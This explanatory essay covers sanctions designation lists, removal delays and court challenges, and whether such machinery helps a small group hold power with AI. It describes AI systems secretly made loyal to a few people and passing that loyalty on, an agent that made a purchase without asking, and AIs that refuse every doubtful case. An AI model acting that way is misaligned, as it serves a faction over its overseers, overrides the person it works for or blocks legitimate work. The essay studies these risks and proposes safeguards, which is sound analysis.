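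He says he solved the problem himself by sending the American government his personal information. OFAC removed both companies on 31 March, 71 days after the announcement and 75 days after the date on its decision. Its notice said that circumstances "no longer warrant" the listings, which suggested that the companies had changed. But a Treasury official admitted to Reuters that there had been a mix-up, according to The Maritime Executive's *Aiming at Venezuela, U.S. Accidentally Sanctions Small Business Owners* (2021).

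Removal from the list helped one man more than the other. The Verona owner's bank soon reopened his accounts, TradeWinds reported, but the Sardinian's bank did not. A week after OFAC corrected its list, he still could not take payments, and his business was effectively closed. When OFAC removes a name, a bank is allowed to serve the customer again but is not obliged to.

The man OFAC had meant to list stayed on the list for nearly four years. OFAC (2025) removed him and the oil company he owned on 13 January 2025, and gave no reason.

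Nicholas Turner, a sanctions lawyer, told the BBC that the government sometimes relies on publicly available online information without verifying it properly, and that innocent targets can need months and a lot of money to correct the mistake. So 71 days may be fairly quick. The two Bazzonis had about the strongest case possible, since they only had to prove who they were. Velden would have to persuade OFAC that it had misjudged her conduct.

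### Kadi and the UN Ombudsperson

For several years, people on the UN's terrorism list had no independent body to petition. This changed largely because of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whom the UN listed in October 2001 as a supporter of al-Qaida. The EU froze his assets two days later, without showing him any evidence.

In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU's freeze on Yassin Kadi's assets. The EU had argued that it was only carrying out a Security Council decision, but the court held that EU measures must respect fundamental rights even when they implement such a decision. The court accepted that the EU need not warn people before first freezing their assets, since they could move their money. But the EU must give them its reasons at the time or soon afterwards, so that they can respond and a court can review those reasons.

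Despite his victory, the court left the freeze on his money in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. Within that time, the European Commission sent him a summary of reasons and listed him again. He sued again and won, with the final judgment in 2013. In that judgment, the court explained what a "sufficiently solid factual basis" requires. Judges must check whether at least one of the reasons is specific enough and supported by evidence, so authorities that keep their evidence secret risk losing.

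In 2009, the Security Council created an Ombudsperson to review petitions from people on its al-Qaida list. The Ombudsperson collects information from governments, meets the petitioner where possible, and assesses whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove a name takes effect unless all 15 members of the committee vote to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. A single government can no longer keep someone on the list just by withholding its consent.

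Petitioning the UN Ombudsperson is probably the most successful safeguard for those who can use it. The Ombudsperson had decided about a hundred petitions by the mid-2020s, and roughly seven in ten ended in removal. The timetable allows about nine months to a year for each. The UN removed Kadi from its list this way in October 2012, almost eleven years after adding him. But the procedure covers only the list now called the ISIL and al-Qaida list. People on other UN lists can apply through an official who passes on their request but cannot recommend removal.

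The Canadian lawyer Kimberly Prost was the first Ombudsperson, from 2010 to 2015. She is now a judge at the International Criminal Court, and the United States listed her in August 2025.

### Courts in Britain

British judges decide for themselves whether a listing is proportionate, meaning whether what it achieves justifies the harm to the person. But they give ministers a lot of latitude in judging what will work in foreign policy. Two Supreme Court cases show how much the outcome can depend on that latitude.

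In October 2009 the Treasury ordered British financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank, because of Iran's nuclear programme. The bank challenged the order in court and won in 2013. A majority of the judges held that the Treasury should have heard the bank's case before making the order, since there was no practical obstacle to doing so. A narrower majority, five to four, also found the order irrational and disproportionate. Any Iranian bank could have financed nuclear purchases, and the Treasury had not explained why it cut off this one and left comparable banks alone.

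Eugene Shvidler, a British citizen born in the Soviet Union, lost his challenge to his sanctions listing at the UK Supreme Court in July 2025. Ministers had listed him in March 2022 because of his ties to Roman Abramovich and his former seat on the board of the steel company Evraz. He argued that freezing everything he owned could not influence the war. The judges held by four to one that his listing could add to the combined pressure of many listings, and that ministers were better placed than the courts to judge whether it would. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the connection between Shvidler's assets and Russia's conduct was far too weak to justify so severe a restriction.

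The majority's reasoning makes individual listings very hard to challenge. Freezing one person's assets will almost never change the course of a war, so if a freeze only has to contribute to a larger effort, listing nearly any wealthy person who meets the criteria will be proportionate. Bank Mellat could point to similar banks that the Treasury had spared, but Shvidler could not win with that argument because the government was listing hundreds of people like him.

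### Courts in the United States

American courts usually ask only whether OFAC's decision was arbitrary or lacked support in its own file, so a judge can uphold a listing without agreeing with it. Listed people have rarely won under this standard. The judge may also see classified parts of the file that the listed person and her lawyers may not, so Velden would be trying to rebut evidence she has never read.

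Listed parties have had more success with constitutional claims, though winning one does not necessarily get them off the list. OFAC froze the assets of the Al Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, in February 2004 and listed it that September. In 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that OFAC had violated the charity's right to due process, because it had disclosed only one of its three reasons for the listing and had done too little to help the charity answer the secret evidence. The court also held that OFAC should have obtained a warrant before freezing the charity's property. But the charity stayed on the list, because the court found enough evidence for the listing and concluded that the charity would have lost even with a fair procedure.

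The other way to challenge a listing is to argue that the statute doesn't authorize it. In August 2022 OFAC listed Tornado Cash, a service that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. The service runs through programs on a public ledger, some of which nobody can alter, switch off or block others from using. Joseph Van Loon and five other users sued. In November 2024 an appeals court ruled for them, holding that IEEPA allows the blocking of "property" and that a program nobody can own or control is not property. OFAC removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

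Van Loon's success probably doesn't help many listed people. The judges gave OFAC no special deference on what "property" means, but they would normally defer to it on whether a trader had supported a blocked company. Velden's shares and bank balance are obviously property.

### The suits over the ICC sanctions

On 24 June 2026, three International Criminal Court judges, Prost, Solomy Balungi Bossa and Reine Alapini-Gansou, sued President Trump and his administration in New York over the sanctions on the court, according to Reuters' *World court judges sue Trump administration over sanctions* (2026). JNS's *International Criminal Court judges sue Trump admin in NY court over sanctions* reports that Prost has to pay cash when she travels outside the EU and Canada, and that Bossa has lost her personal Google email.

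Open Society Justice Initiative's *Memorandum of Law in Support for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) sets out the plaintiffs' arguments that there was no real national emergency, that the sanctions conflicted with Acts of Congress and that their listings were arbitrary. Prost and Bossa, who had bank accounts in New York, added a due process claim.

On 23 November, Judge Jesse Furman dismissed all but one claim and refused to suspend the US sanctions on International Criminal Court judges, according to Fredly's *Judge Refuses To Block Trump’s Sanctions On ICC Judges Who Targeted US* (2026). He called the sanctions a sharp departure from American support for independent international judges, but one he was "not free to second-guess", as quoted in JNS's *International Criminal Court judges lose bid to block Trump sanctions*.

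The surviving claim is that Secretary of State Marco Rubio acted arbitrarily or abused his discretion in choosing these three judges. Furman could not yet rule on it because he had not seen the administrative record, the file Rubio based his decision on. In December 2026 the case was still pending and all three judges were still listed. They seem unlikely to win even once Furman has the file, because the executive order covers foreigners who took part in certain investigations, and nobody disputes that the judges did.

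The suit did not deter further sanctions either. The United States listed the court itself in October, while the case was under way (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*).

A lawsuit got Francesca Albanese, the UN expert, off the US sanctions list for a week. Her husband and daughter sued in February 2026, and on 13 May Judge Richard Leon found that the sanctions probably violated her freedom of speech. OFAC removed her name on 20 May. Two days later an appeals court suspended Leon's order, according to JNS's *US appeals court reinstates sanctions against Francesca Albanese*. She was back on the list on 27 May, according to Daily Sabah's *US reimposes sanctions on UN expert Francesca Albanese*. In June the appeals court let the sanctions continue while the case proceeds, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Francesca Albanese loses legal bid to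 maintain suspension of US sanctions*.

The US government argues that a foreigner speaking abroad has no American free-speech rights. JNS's *Trump admin challenges injunction lifting sanctions on Francesa Albanese* reports that the government also suggested exempting Albanese's husband and daughter instead of lifting the sanctions on her. If the courts accept the free-speech argument, most people whom the United States lists for what they say will have no free-speech claim of their own.

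Americans who want to work with the listed people have been much more successful. Two law professors won a permanent injunction against the order's ban on providing services, because the ban penalised speech according to its content (SDNY Blog, *Judge Furman Permanently Enjoins Executive Order Penalizing Providing Services to Sanctioned Persons*). After two advocacy groups brought a similar case, Judge Furman extended the protection on 23 November to everyone who provides or receives "speech-based services", according to Common Dreams' *'Landmark' Ruling Bars Trump From Punishing Americans Who Work With ICC*. He gave the parties until 1 December to propose wording for his final order.

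An American can therefore send the ICC evidence without risking prison. But the ruling leaves the asset freezes in place, as Truthout's *Federal Judge Permanently Bars Trump From Penalizing Groups Working With the ICC* notes, so the ICC's judges are still without their bank accounts.

A new President has so far been a better remedy than any of these suits. In September 2020 the first Trump administration listed the court's prosecutor and one of her colleagues. President Biden ended the emergency behind those listings on 1 April 2021 (OFAC, 2021).

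### How long does it take to get off a list?

No government seems to publish how many people petition for removal, how many succeed and how long they wait. OFAC says it removes hundreds of names a year, but these include people who have died and people whose listings became irrelevant when policy changed. The EU's courts have annulled only a small minority of its more than 2,500 Russia listings since 2022. The dates of individual cases are easier to establish.

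| Who | Days from listing to outcome | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two Bazzoni companies (US) | 71 | OFAC removed them after a mistake |
| Alexandre de Moraes (US) | 135 | OFAC removed him after relations with Brazil improved |
| Francesca Albanese (US) | 315 | OFAC removed her on a judge's order, then restored her seven days later |
| Bossa and Alapini-Gansou (US) | 536 | A judge refused to suspend the sanctions; still listed |
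| Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven (EU) | 772 | A court annulled their first listings; later listings kept them on |
| Tornado Cash (US) | 956 | OFAC removed it after losing in court |
| Eugene Shvidler (UK) | 1,223 | The Supreme Court ruled against him |
| Yassin Kadi (UN) | 4,006 | The UN removed him after the Ombudsperson's review |

These cases were chosen because they are well known, so the waits for ordinary people who petition quietly may be longer or shorter. Some of the delay also comes from the listed people. The three ICC judges waited between ten months and just over a year before suing, and Furman then ruled within 152 days.

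Freezing assets is still far faster than getting a listing removed. MidFirst's badly configured screening took fourteen days to catch two listed customers, and a bank that loads and checks new names daily usually needs only one or two days. The Bazzoni companies, which had the simplest case and the fastest removal in the table, waited 71 days. Winning in court may not end a freeze either. The EU renews its Russia listings every six months, and the judgment Fridman and Aven won in April 2024 covered only the earlier decisions.

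A court can sometimes act faster. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the phone maker Xiaomi on a list of companies with alleged ties to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. A judge suspended the measure in March because the evidence was too weak. But this was a separate list with milder effects, and Xiaomi could afford excellent lawyers. Turner told the BBC that smaller companies might not have the resources to fight.

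### Could review be fast without warning the target?

Governments have a good reason to freeze assets before holding a hearing. As the EU's judges accepted in Kadi's case, holding the hearing first would often give the target time to move the assets out of reach.

But someone independent could review the file without the target being told, just as a judge can issue a search warrant without the suspect knowing. In the Al Haramain case, the government warned that assets could disappear, and the court answered that OFAC could seek a warrant in secret beforehand, or freeze first in an emergency and then seek one. Since officials often prepare listings for weeks, a judge's check would add little delay. A judge who asked for proof of who owned the Verona company might have prevented Bazzoni's 71 days on the list.

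A hearing soon after the freeze would also help, because the listed person knows some facts that nobody else does. In US civil courts, a restraining order issued without notice normally expires after 14 days unless a judge extends it. Under a similar rule for sanctions, OFAC would freeze Velden's money immediately and then have two weeks to defend the listing before a judge, while the money stayed frozen.

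The workload looks manageable. OFAC made 1,764 new listings in 2025. If a judge spent two hours on each, which is only a guess, they would take about 3,500 hours, or full-time work for two or three judges. Many listings at once would be harder to handle. Britain's 370 listings in one day would take 740 hours, so ten judges working seven hours a day would need about eleven working days, which is slightly too long. In practice, many listed people would not object at once, and a complicated ownership dispute would need far longer than two hours. A first hearing could deal with identity and whether there is any real evidence, and leave the rest for a full review within months.

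The two weeks would have to start when the person learns of the listing. The Verona Bazzoni apparently learned of his from his bank after 13 days, so if the two weeks had started on the day of the listing, he would have had one day left to find a lawyer. OFAC had published his company's address and could have written to him on the day it listed him.

Britain's urgent listings expire unless a minister, rather than a judge, decides to continue them. Canada's freezes had no early hearing. Neither country combined a quick freeze with a quick decision by someone outside the government.

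Fast review would probably work well for listings based on mistaken identity or no evidence. It would do much less for people who plainly meet criteria that are themselves unfair. Rubio could quickly show that two ICC judges had voted against Israel, and under the executive order a court would probably have to uphold their listing just as quickly. Helping people in their position would require narrower criteria, or reviewing judges willing to ask whether a listing is justified as well as whether it fits the order.

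Even a quick ruling in Velden's favour, on the fourteenth day, would not reopen an account that her bank in Singapore had closed on the first, as the Sardinian Bazzoni found. OFAC could mark new entries as provisional and tell banks to freeze such accounts but not close them. American banks would have to comply, but a foreign bank that was never legally required to act on the listing could still close her account to avoid the trouble of keeping her as a customer.

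## Does this machinery make it easier for a few people to hold power with AI?

In Forethought's April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use the weapons, civil servants to run the government, and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, so a ruler has to keep enough of them willing. If AI systems did this work and obeyed only the ruler, he would no longer need these people's consent.

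"AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power" describes three ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace staff with AI that obeys him. Someone at an AI company could secretly make its systems loyal to himself, and those systems could pass that loyalty on to the newer ones they help build. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than their opponents.

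Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about armies, and everything they describe requires AI much more capable than what existed when they wrote. But they also think that loyal AI in the civil service could help an elected leader go after political opponents and gradually escape checks on their power. Sanctions screening is relevant to this argument because a listing already needs little cooperation from the people who carry it out. If Marta Velden's payment triggers an alert and the analyst refuses to work on it, the payment stays on hold.

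### The argument applied to finance

For finance, the argument would go like this:

1. A few people decide who is on the list.
2. Banks and other institutions carry out a listing automatically.
3. Listed people cannot easily switch to something else.
4. Review comes after the freeze and is slow.

If all four premises are true, a few officials can shut someone out of finance without persuading many others to help. But this does not yet mean that they can hold on to power by doing so, which takes a fifth premise:

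5. Shutting opponents out of finance does a lot to protect a ruler.

A few people control the American and British lists, but not the EU or UN lists. On 24 August 2026 the US Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast, a campaign to isolate Iran financially. That day, according to The Legal 500's *Treasury Conducting “Operation Economic Outcast” To Financially Isolate Iran* (2026), the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and ships, declared that anyone operating in any of five sectors of Iran's economy could be sanctioned, and indefinitely suspended some general licences. Seventeen days later it announced that it would normally refuse applications for specific licences. One office did all this, and none of it needed a vote in Congress.

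However, more people work on a sanctions listing than decide whether to make it. The US Treasury's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Impact Assessment* (2026) describes the work that investigators and lawyers do on listings. These staff could refuse to prepare a listing they thought was dishonest.

Banks enforce listings more or less automatically when the law requires it and their software works. Starling's software did not work for more than five years. Bank managers still have a choice when the law does not require a freeze, and the judges in The Hague lost European accounts because managers chose to close them.

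Listed states and billionaires can often switch to something else, but salaried employees mostly can't. Losing American services may also do more harm as people rely more on AI. The Legal 500's *Artificial Intelligence And OFAC Sanctions* (2026) notes that OFAC's ordinary rules apply to AI services. An American company would therefore generally need a licence to let Velden use its models. If other commodities traders come to depend on such models, she would have trouble competing even with a working bank account.

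The premise about slow review is easy to confirm for the United States, where OFAC took 71 days to correct even an obvious mistake.

There is much less evidence that financial exclusion protects a ruler. The International Criminal Court has not visibly changed course, and the freezes in Ottawa may have mattered less than the police operation. Neither case involved a serious threat to a government's hold on power. Exclusion would probably do more harm to an opposition party or a newspaper than to an individual opponent, because an organisation can't easily pay its staff and rent in cash.

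Most of this machinery is also older than modern AI. Congress passed IEEPA in 1977, and MidFirst's vendor was checking customers' names in 2020, before large language models were good enough to help. Ordinary software was enough to make an analyst's refusal nearly useless to a listed person. This supports the general claim that automation can remove a chance to refuse, but it is weak evidence that AI could replace soldiers, because their work is far harder to automate than comparing names.

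### What AI would add

The most direct effect would be to make longer lists workable, since every new name now takes some bank staff time. Assuming Starling checked only the British list, its 48,000 alerts come to roughly 16 for each of the 3,088 people on it.

Suppose a government listed 100,000 people. At the same rate, a bank of Starling's size would get about 1.6 million alerts. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take staff about 130,000 hours, or more than 70 working years. If AI correctly settled 95 percent of them, the rest would take staff less than four working years. The experiments on clearing alerts suggest this may be possible, though the models also cleared some people who were really on the list.

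The burden of screening on banks gives American officials a reason to remove outdated entries from the sanctions list, but it hasn't stopped them from making the list longer. In 2026 the Treasury began removing such entries, partly to make screening easier for banks. The Straits Times' *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list* describes the second round, in July, which removed dead people and their associated listings, defunct drug traffickers and 33 Iraq-related entities that had been on the list since 1991 or 1992. The two rounds removed 160 of more than 17,000 entries, or less than 1 percent. In 2025 alone, OFAC had added eleven times as many names as the two rounds removed.

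AI could also help trace ownership. Applying the 50 Percent Rule can mean reading corporate records from several countries, and a language model could read far more of them than a team of investigators. But The Legal 500 warns that AI can produce false identities and company documents, which would make it easier to hide an owner. It is hard to say whether investigators or owners would gain more. An owner has to hide only one link in a chain of companies to block an investigation, but also has to keep real control of the assets without leaving traces.

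The third use would be choosing targets and drafting the case against them. OFAC builds its lists from sources such as news articles, company filings, commercial databases and intelligence, and language models are good at searching and summarising this kind of material. OFAC also has data that nobody else has, in the reports that banks file on blocked payments, which its staff already check for anything unusual.

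Officials could use AI to search these reports for new people to list. If a bank blocks Velden's $200,000 payment, its report also identifies her supplier in Istanbul. A program could then search the supplier's other dealings for signs of "material support". If 1,000 listed people each had 20 business partners in such reports, the program would have up to 20,000 candidates. Most would be innocent or too minor to pursue, but officials could have a draft file on each.

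Using AI to draft the files for new listings probably matters more for the concentration of power than using it to clear alerts. Bank staff who refuse to work can already do little for a listed person, but OFAC's researchers and lawyers can still stop a bad listing before it happens. If a model drafted the files and a few loyal officials approved them, the people who control the list would need far fewer staff.

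Listed people could use AI as well. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative*, since 29 June 2026 they have been able to ask for removal through an online portal, and to request some of the information behind their listing. A language model could help Velden write a petition without an expensive lawyer, but it couldn't make OFAC answer sooner.

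### Do governments already use AI to choose whom to list?

There seems to be no public evidence that automated sanctions screening makes it easier for a few people to hold power with AI, but there is little evidence either way, and most of it comes from one American department.

The best source is the US Treasury's privacy assessment of March 2026. It covers the computer system that OFAC uses to identify, investigate and list targets, from collecting evidence to final approval and publication. In the assessment, OFAC states that no part of the system uses AI. This is OFAC's own declaration, and it applies only to that system. An analyst could still use a chatbot elsewhere to summarise a company's records and then copy the result into the file.

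Treasury staff do have such tools. Malik (2025), in *U.S. Department of the Treasury's AI Strategy for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, describes a limited trial of an AI chat program among employees in legal, policy and other roles. Malik, the department's chief AI officer, also includes detecting sanctions evasion among the Treasury's uses of AI, but doesn't mention choosing whom to list. A program that finds suspicious payments could easily suggest people to investigate, so detecting evasion is closer to choosing whom to list than it sounds.

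The Treasury's intelligence office, which analyses information for the department's decisions, had no AI between June 2023 and April 2024, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). Its staff mainly blamed a lack of money, but also mentioned a shortage of trained people and inadequate computers. AI has improved a lot since then, so the finding is weak evidence about the office's work now, but it shows that a department can fall well behind what the technology allows.

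The closest documented use is in tax. The Treasury published an inventory of its AI systems in January 2026, and National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* counts sixty uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Many of the enforcement uses involve audits of individuals, companies and partnerships. An audit can end in a penalty, so an AI system that influences whom the IRS audits also influences whom it punishes. But an audited taxpayer can respond before the IRS imposes a penalty, whereas a person on a sanctions list loses access to her money before she can respond. The inventory leaves out classified systems, and a government that used AI to pick sanctions targets might well classify that system.

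### Could other states, courts or banks stop it?

One objection is that no single group controls every list. Rival governments keep their own, and China doesn't want to enforce America's. The Straits Times' *Bessent urges more disruption to Iran's financing, will review US sanctions list* reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, asked European governments to list Iran's financiers. He had to ask because he couldn't order them to. With control divided this way, one group is very unlikely to be able to shut a person out of finance everywhere.

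It does much less to protect people from their own government, which needs only its own list. Allies also tend to follow each other. Thirteen days after OFAC said it would normally refuse licences for dealings with Iran, Britain announced a similar policy for listed Iranian banks operating there.

Courts can overrule a listing, but usually only after the harm is done. The Canadian rulings came too late to help the drivers in Ottawa, though they may prevent a repeat.

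Foreign banks can legally keep a customer whom only the United States has listed, but OFAC can penalize them severely for doing so. On 5 October 2026 it warned foreign banks dealing with sanctioned Iranian institutions that it could target them at any time without notice, according to The National Law Review's *Treasury Expands Operation Economic Outcast Toolbox With Focus on Foreign Financial Institutions*. In August the Treasury proposed barring American banks from holding correspondent accounts for Banque Misr UAE, the Emirati arm of an Egyptian bank.

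Very large banks may be able to resist. Mondaq's *Too Big To Sanction?* notes that most banks OFAC has listed in recent years were already cut off from much of the world economy. VTB, which OFAC listed again in September 2026, had been on the list since 2022. Washington would probably hesitate to list a big bank that still had normal connections, because ordinary depositors could lose access to their money and the bank's government might have to rescue it. If several such banks refused an order together, they would be much safer than one bank refusing alone.

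Banks would also have more reason to refuse if the order's legality were in doubt. They obey OFAC because they expect courts to support it. Suppose a president lost an election, refused to leave and ordered OFAC to list the winner's advisers. Each bank would have to decide whether the order was valid, and its lawyers, directors and foreign partners would all influence that decision. A ruler without a clear legal claim to office would therefore need the cooperation of many people again.

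Another objection is that an official who can stop Velden's payments still needs someone else to arrest her. Financial exclusion itself depends on force to some extent, since banks comply partly because the government could prosecute them. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could stage a coup with a designation list. The machinery is better suited to a government that already controls the police and wants to deter opposition. Such a government could freeze a critic's money without the arrest, trial and photographs that might turn the public against it.

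A government that lists too many people may drive them to other financial channels. An article on Mondaq raises the question of whether the United States has reached the point where listing large banks would move more business beyond the reach of American regulators. This shift seems to happen slowly. According to the US Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026), even Russia and Iran still rely mainly on ordinary currencies, though they use digital assets when they can. Individuals have fewer alternatives than either country.

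The number of people on a sanctions list affects how many alternatives to bank payments they have. If a government freezes the accounts of 50 people, no shop will change how it takes payment. If it freezes the accounts of a million, many shops will accept cash or tokens because they want the customers, and landlords may do the same. AI could let banks handle a list that long, but the list would probably exclude each person less completely.

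### What if an intruder controls the list?

Someone could also gain access to the list without any legal authority. In December 2024 the software contractor BeyondTrust told the Treasury that hackers had stolen a key to its remote technical support service. The hackers had used the key to get into Treasury workstations and read unclassified documents.

Unnamed American officials said the hackers worked for the Chinese government and had reached OFAC, according to *Treasury's sanctions office hacked by Chinese government, officials say*, a Washington Post article reprinted in the Daily Herald. China called the accusation groundless. Fortune (2025) reported that the Treasury took the service offline and said it had no evidence that the hackers still had access.

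Current and former officials thought China would mainly want to know which Chinese companies OFAC might list next. OFAC keeps classified evidence separately, but drafts and emails on its ordinary systems could be enough to identify a target. If intruders read those files and warned Velden a week before her listing, she could empty her accounts before any bank checked her name and froze them.

The hackers appeared to be looking for information, and there's no sign that they altered any entries. Changing the list would be worse. If someone added a false name, many banks would download it that night and start blocking payments. The entry would have no legal force, but the banks' software couldn't distinguish it from a real one. OFAC would probably notice quickly, because it normally announces new listings and the victim would complain.

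A small change to an existing entry could go unnoticed for longer. If an intruder changed Velden's date of birth by twenty years, some screening software would lower her match score and some analysts would clear her alerts. A bank that compared the new file with the old one would see the change, but might take it for a routine correction because OFAC regularly updates entries.

An AI system inside OFAC would create a similar risk. OFAC uses one computer system to store the evidence, support the approvals and publish the list. Someone who gave the AI a secret loyalty, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear, might be able to influence all three steps without breaking in.

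### How much would safeguards slow down a freeze?

Several possible safeguards would take effect only after the target's assets are frozen, and others would add little delay. Governments would therefore still largely be able to act before the target moves money, which is a reason they often give for keeping safeguards weak. The delays in this table are estimates.

| Safeguard | Delay before the freeze | What it would not prevent |
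|---|---|---|
| Approval by two independent people | Hours, if the file is ready | Abuse by a ruler who controls both |
| Automatic expiry | None | Renewal without a real review |
| A judge's confirmation within two weeks | None | Listings that meet unfair criteria |
| A living allowance from the frozen money | None | The loss of a business or organisation |
| A public log of every change | Seconds | Abuse that officials commit openly |
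| AI that follows the law | Seconds, or longer if it refers a case to a person | Lawful but unfair listings |

Requiring two people to approve a listing helps only if they don't answer to the same boss. The American officials who review a listing all work for the President, so adding another would change little. A judge or an official with a fixed term would be a better second approver. OFAC could also require two people to publish any change to the list, which would make it harder for an intruder to alter. Tether already requires several approvals for a freeze, which causes a short delay.

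Automatic expiry would have removed the early-1990s Iraqi entries decades sooner, unless someone had found a reason to keep them. Bessent has warned that sanctions left in place for years can have unpredictable effects. But if each of 17,000 entries expired after two years, OFAC would have to consider about 34 renewals every working day. AI could draft the renewals, and officials might approve them without reading much of them. The law could require at least one new piece of evidence for each renewal, so OFAC couldn't just resubmit the old file.

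A living allowance would do the most for salaried people. It could let every listed individual spend $3,000 a month of her own frozen money through an ordinary account. Even if 10,000 people used the full amount, the total would be $360 million a year, about 1 percent of the $30 billion frozen from listed Russians by June 2022. Banks could enforce the limit with the software they already have. Some money would reach dangerous people, so governments might set the allowance lower for terrorism listings. The allowance would also make a listing much less useful for pressuring a judge, without returning an oligarch's fortune. But it would help less abroad, where OFAC can't make banks keep an account open.

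A public log would record each addition, removal and correction, who approved it and under which rule. Each record could include a code calculated from the one before it, so that nobody could rewrite an old record without changing every later code. OFAC already publishes most changes, but it doesn't disclose every approval or whether AI drafted the case. A log would have helped more in Canada, where police sent names to banks without publishing them. A log can hide people's names and still show how many the police listed and when.

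Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI developers make their systems follow the law and that governments buy AI for critical work from several providers. At OFAC, a law-following system could refuse to write that Velden had supplied a listed company if the file contained no evidence of it. A system that clears alerts at a bank could do much less, because it would see only her name and details, not the reasons for listing her.

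A law-following AI may not help if the law itself is the problem. It would probably agree to draft the listings of the judges in The Hague, since they fit the executive order. The law may also be unclear. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that it's hard to say how much legal risk an AI should accept, or whom it should obey when authorities disagree. An AI that refused in every doubtful case would block many legitimate listings, while one that always deferred to the President would add no protection. Sending doubtful cases to an independent lawyer would take longer but seems much safer than either. A government could still switch to a more obedient model, which is a good reason to publish which model it uses and how often that model refuses.

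### Financial access as a control on AI agents

The same machinery could also help control AI. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Peter Denton suggests limiting what AI agents can do by limiting their access to money. An AI agent is a program that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. Denton works on the Bank's payment operations, but the views are his own.

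An AI agent with money can hire people, buy advertising or rent computers to run more copies of itself. It may be spread across several countries, with no single machine to switch off. But any bank, card network or payment company it relies on could refuse its payments. Denton bases this argument on Farrell and Newman's chokepoint theory and on existing sanctions checks, which he thinks can work without catching every payment.

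He suggests that owners could be required to register any account an agent controls, and that regulators could cap the agent's spending, limit what it buys or flag unusual payments. Regulators could also prepare to block agents in an emergency. In one minor case, an agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post journalist without asking him first. A spending cap or a required confirmation would have prevented the purchase, and neither needs a designation list.

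Blocking a payment does less damage than shutting down a data centre, and regulators can reverse it within minutes. It could also make an AI-enabled coup harder, since a small group whose AI systems needed to buy equipment or services would depend on banks it didn't control.

It would probably work worst against the most capable agents. An agent could persuade someone to lend it an account, or use a company whose owner nobody had checked, as listed people already do. Denton accepts that agents could use cryptocurrency but expects exchanges and token issuers to remain chokepoints. Some of them may not cooperate, though. The Treasury warned Congress that some countries regulate them weakly or not at all.

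Denton wants a two-tier system that restricts agents and leaves people's own finances alone. This will be difficult when the agent is working for a person. If Velden's trading firm used an agent to pay its suppliers, a regulator who blocked the agent would also stop the firm's payments, even if Velden had never appeared on any list. Banks would also need to know whether a person or a program had started each payment, which would give them and the government more information about everyone.

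Denton leaves open who should hold this power, mentioning central banks, consumer regulators and a new authority. OFAC would be a poor choice, because officials who can already freeze a person's money could then also stop the software she uses to earn more. It would be safer to give the power to a separate body that needs a judge's approval to block an agent for more than a few days. It would also be safer to let the owner make essential payments by hand while the agent is blocked.
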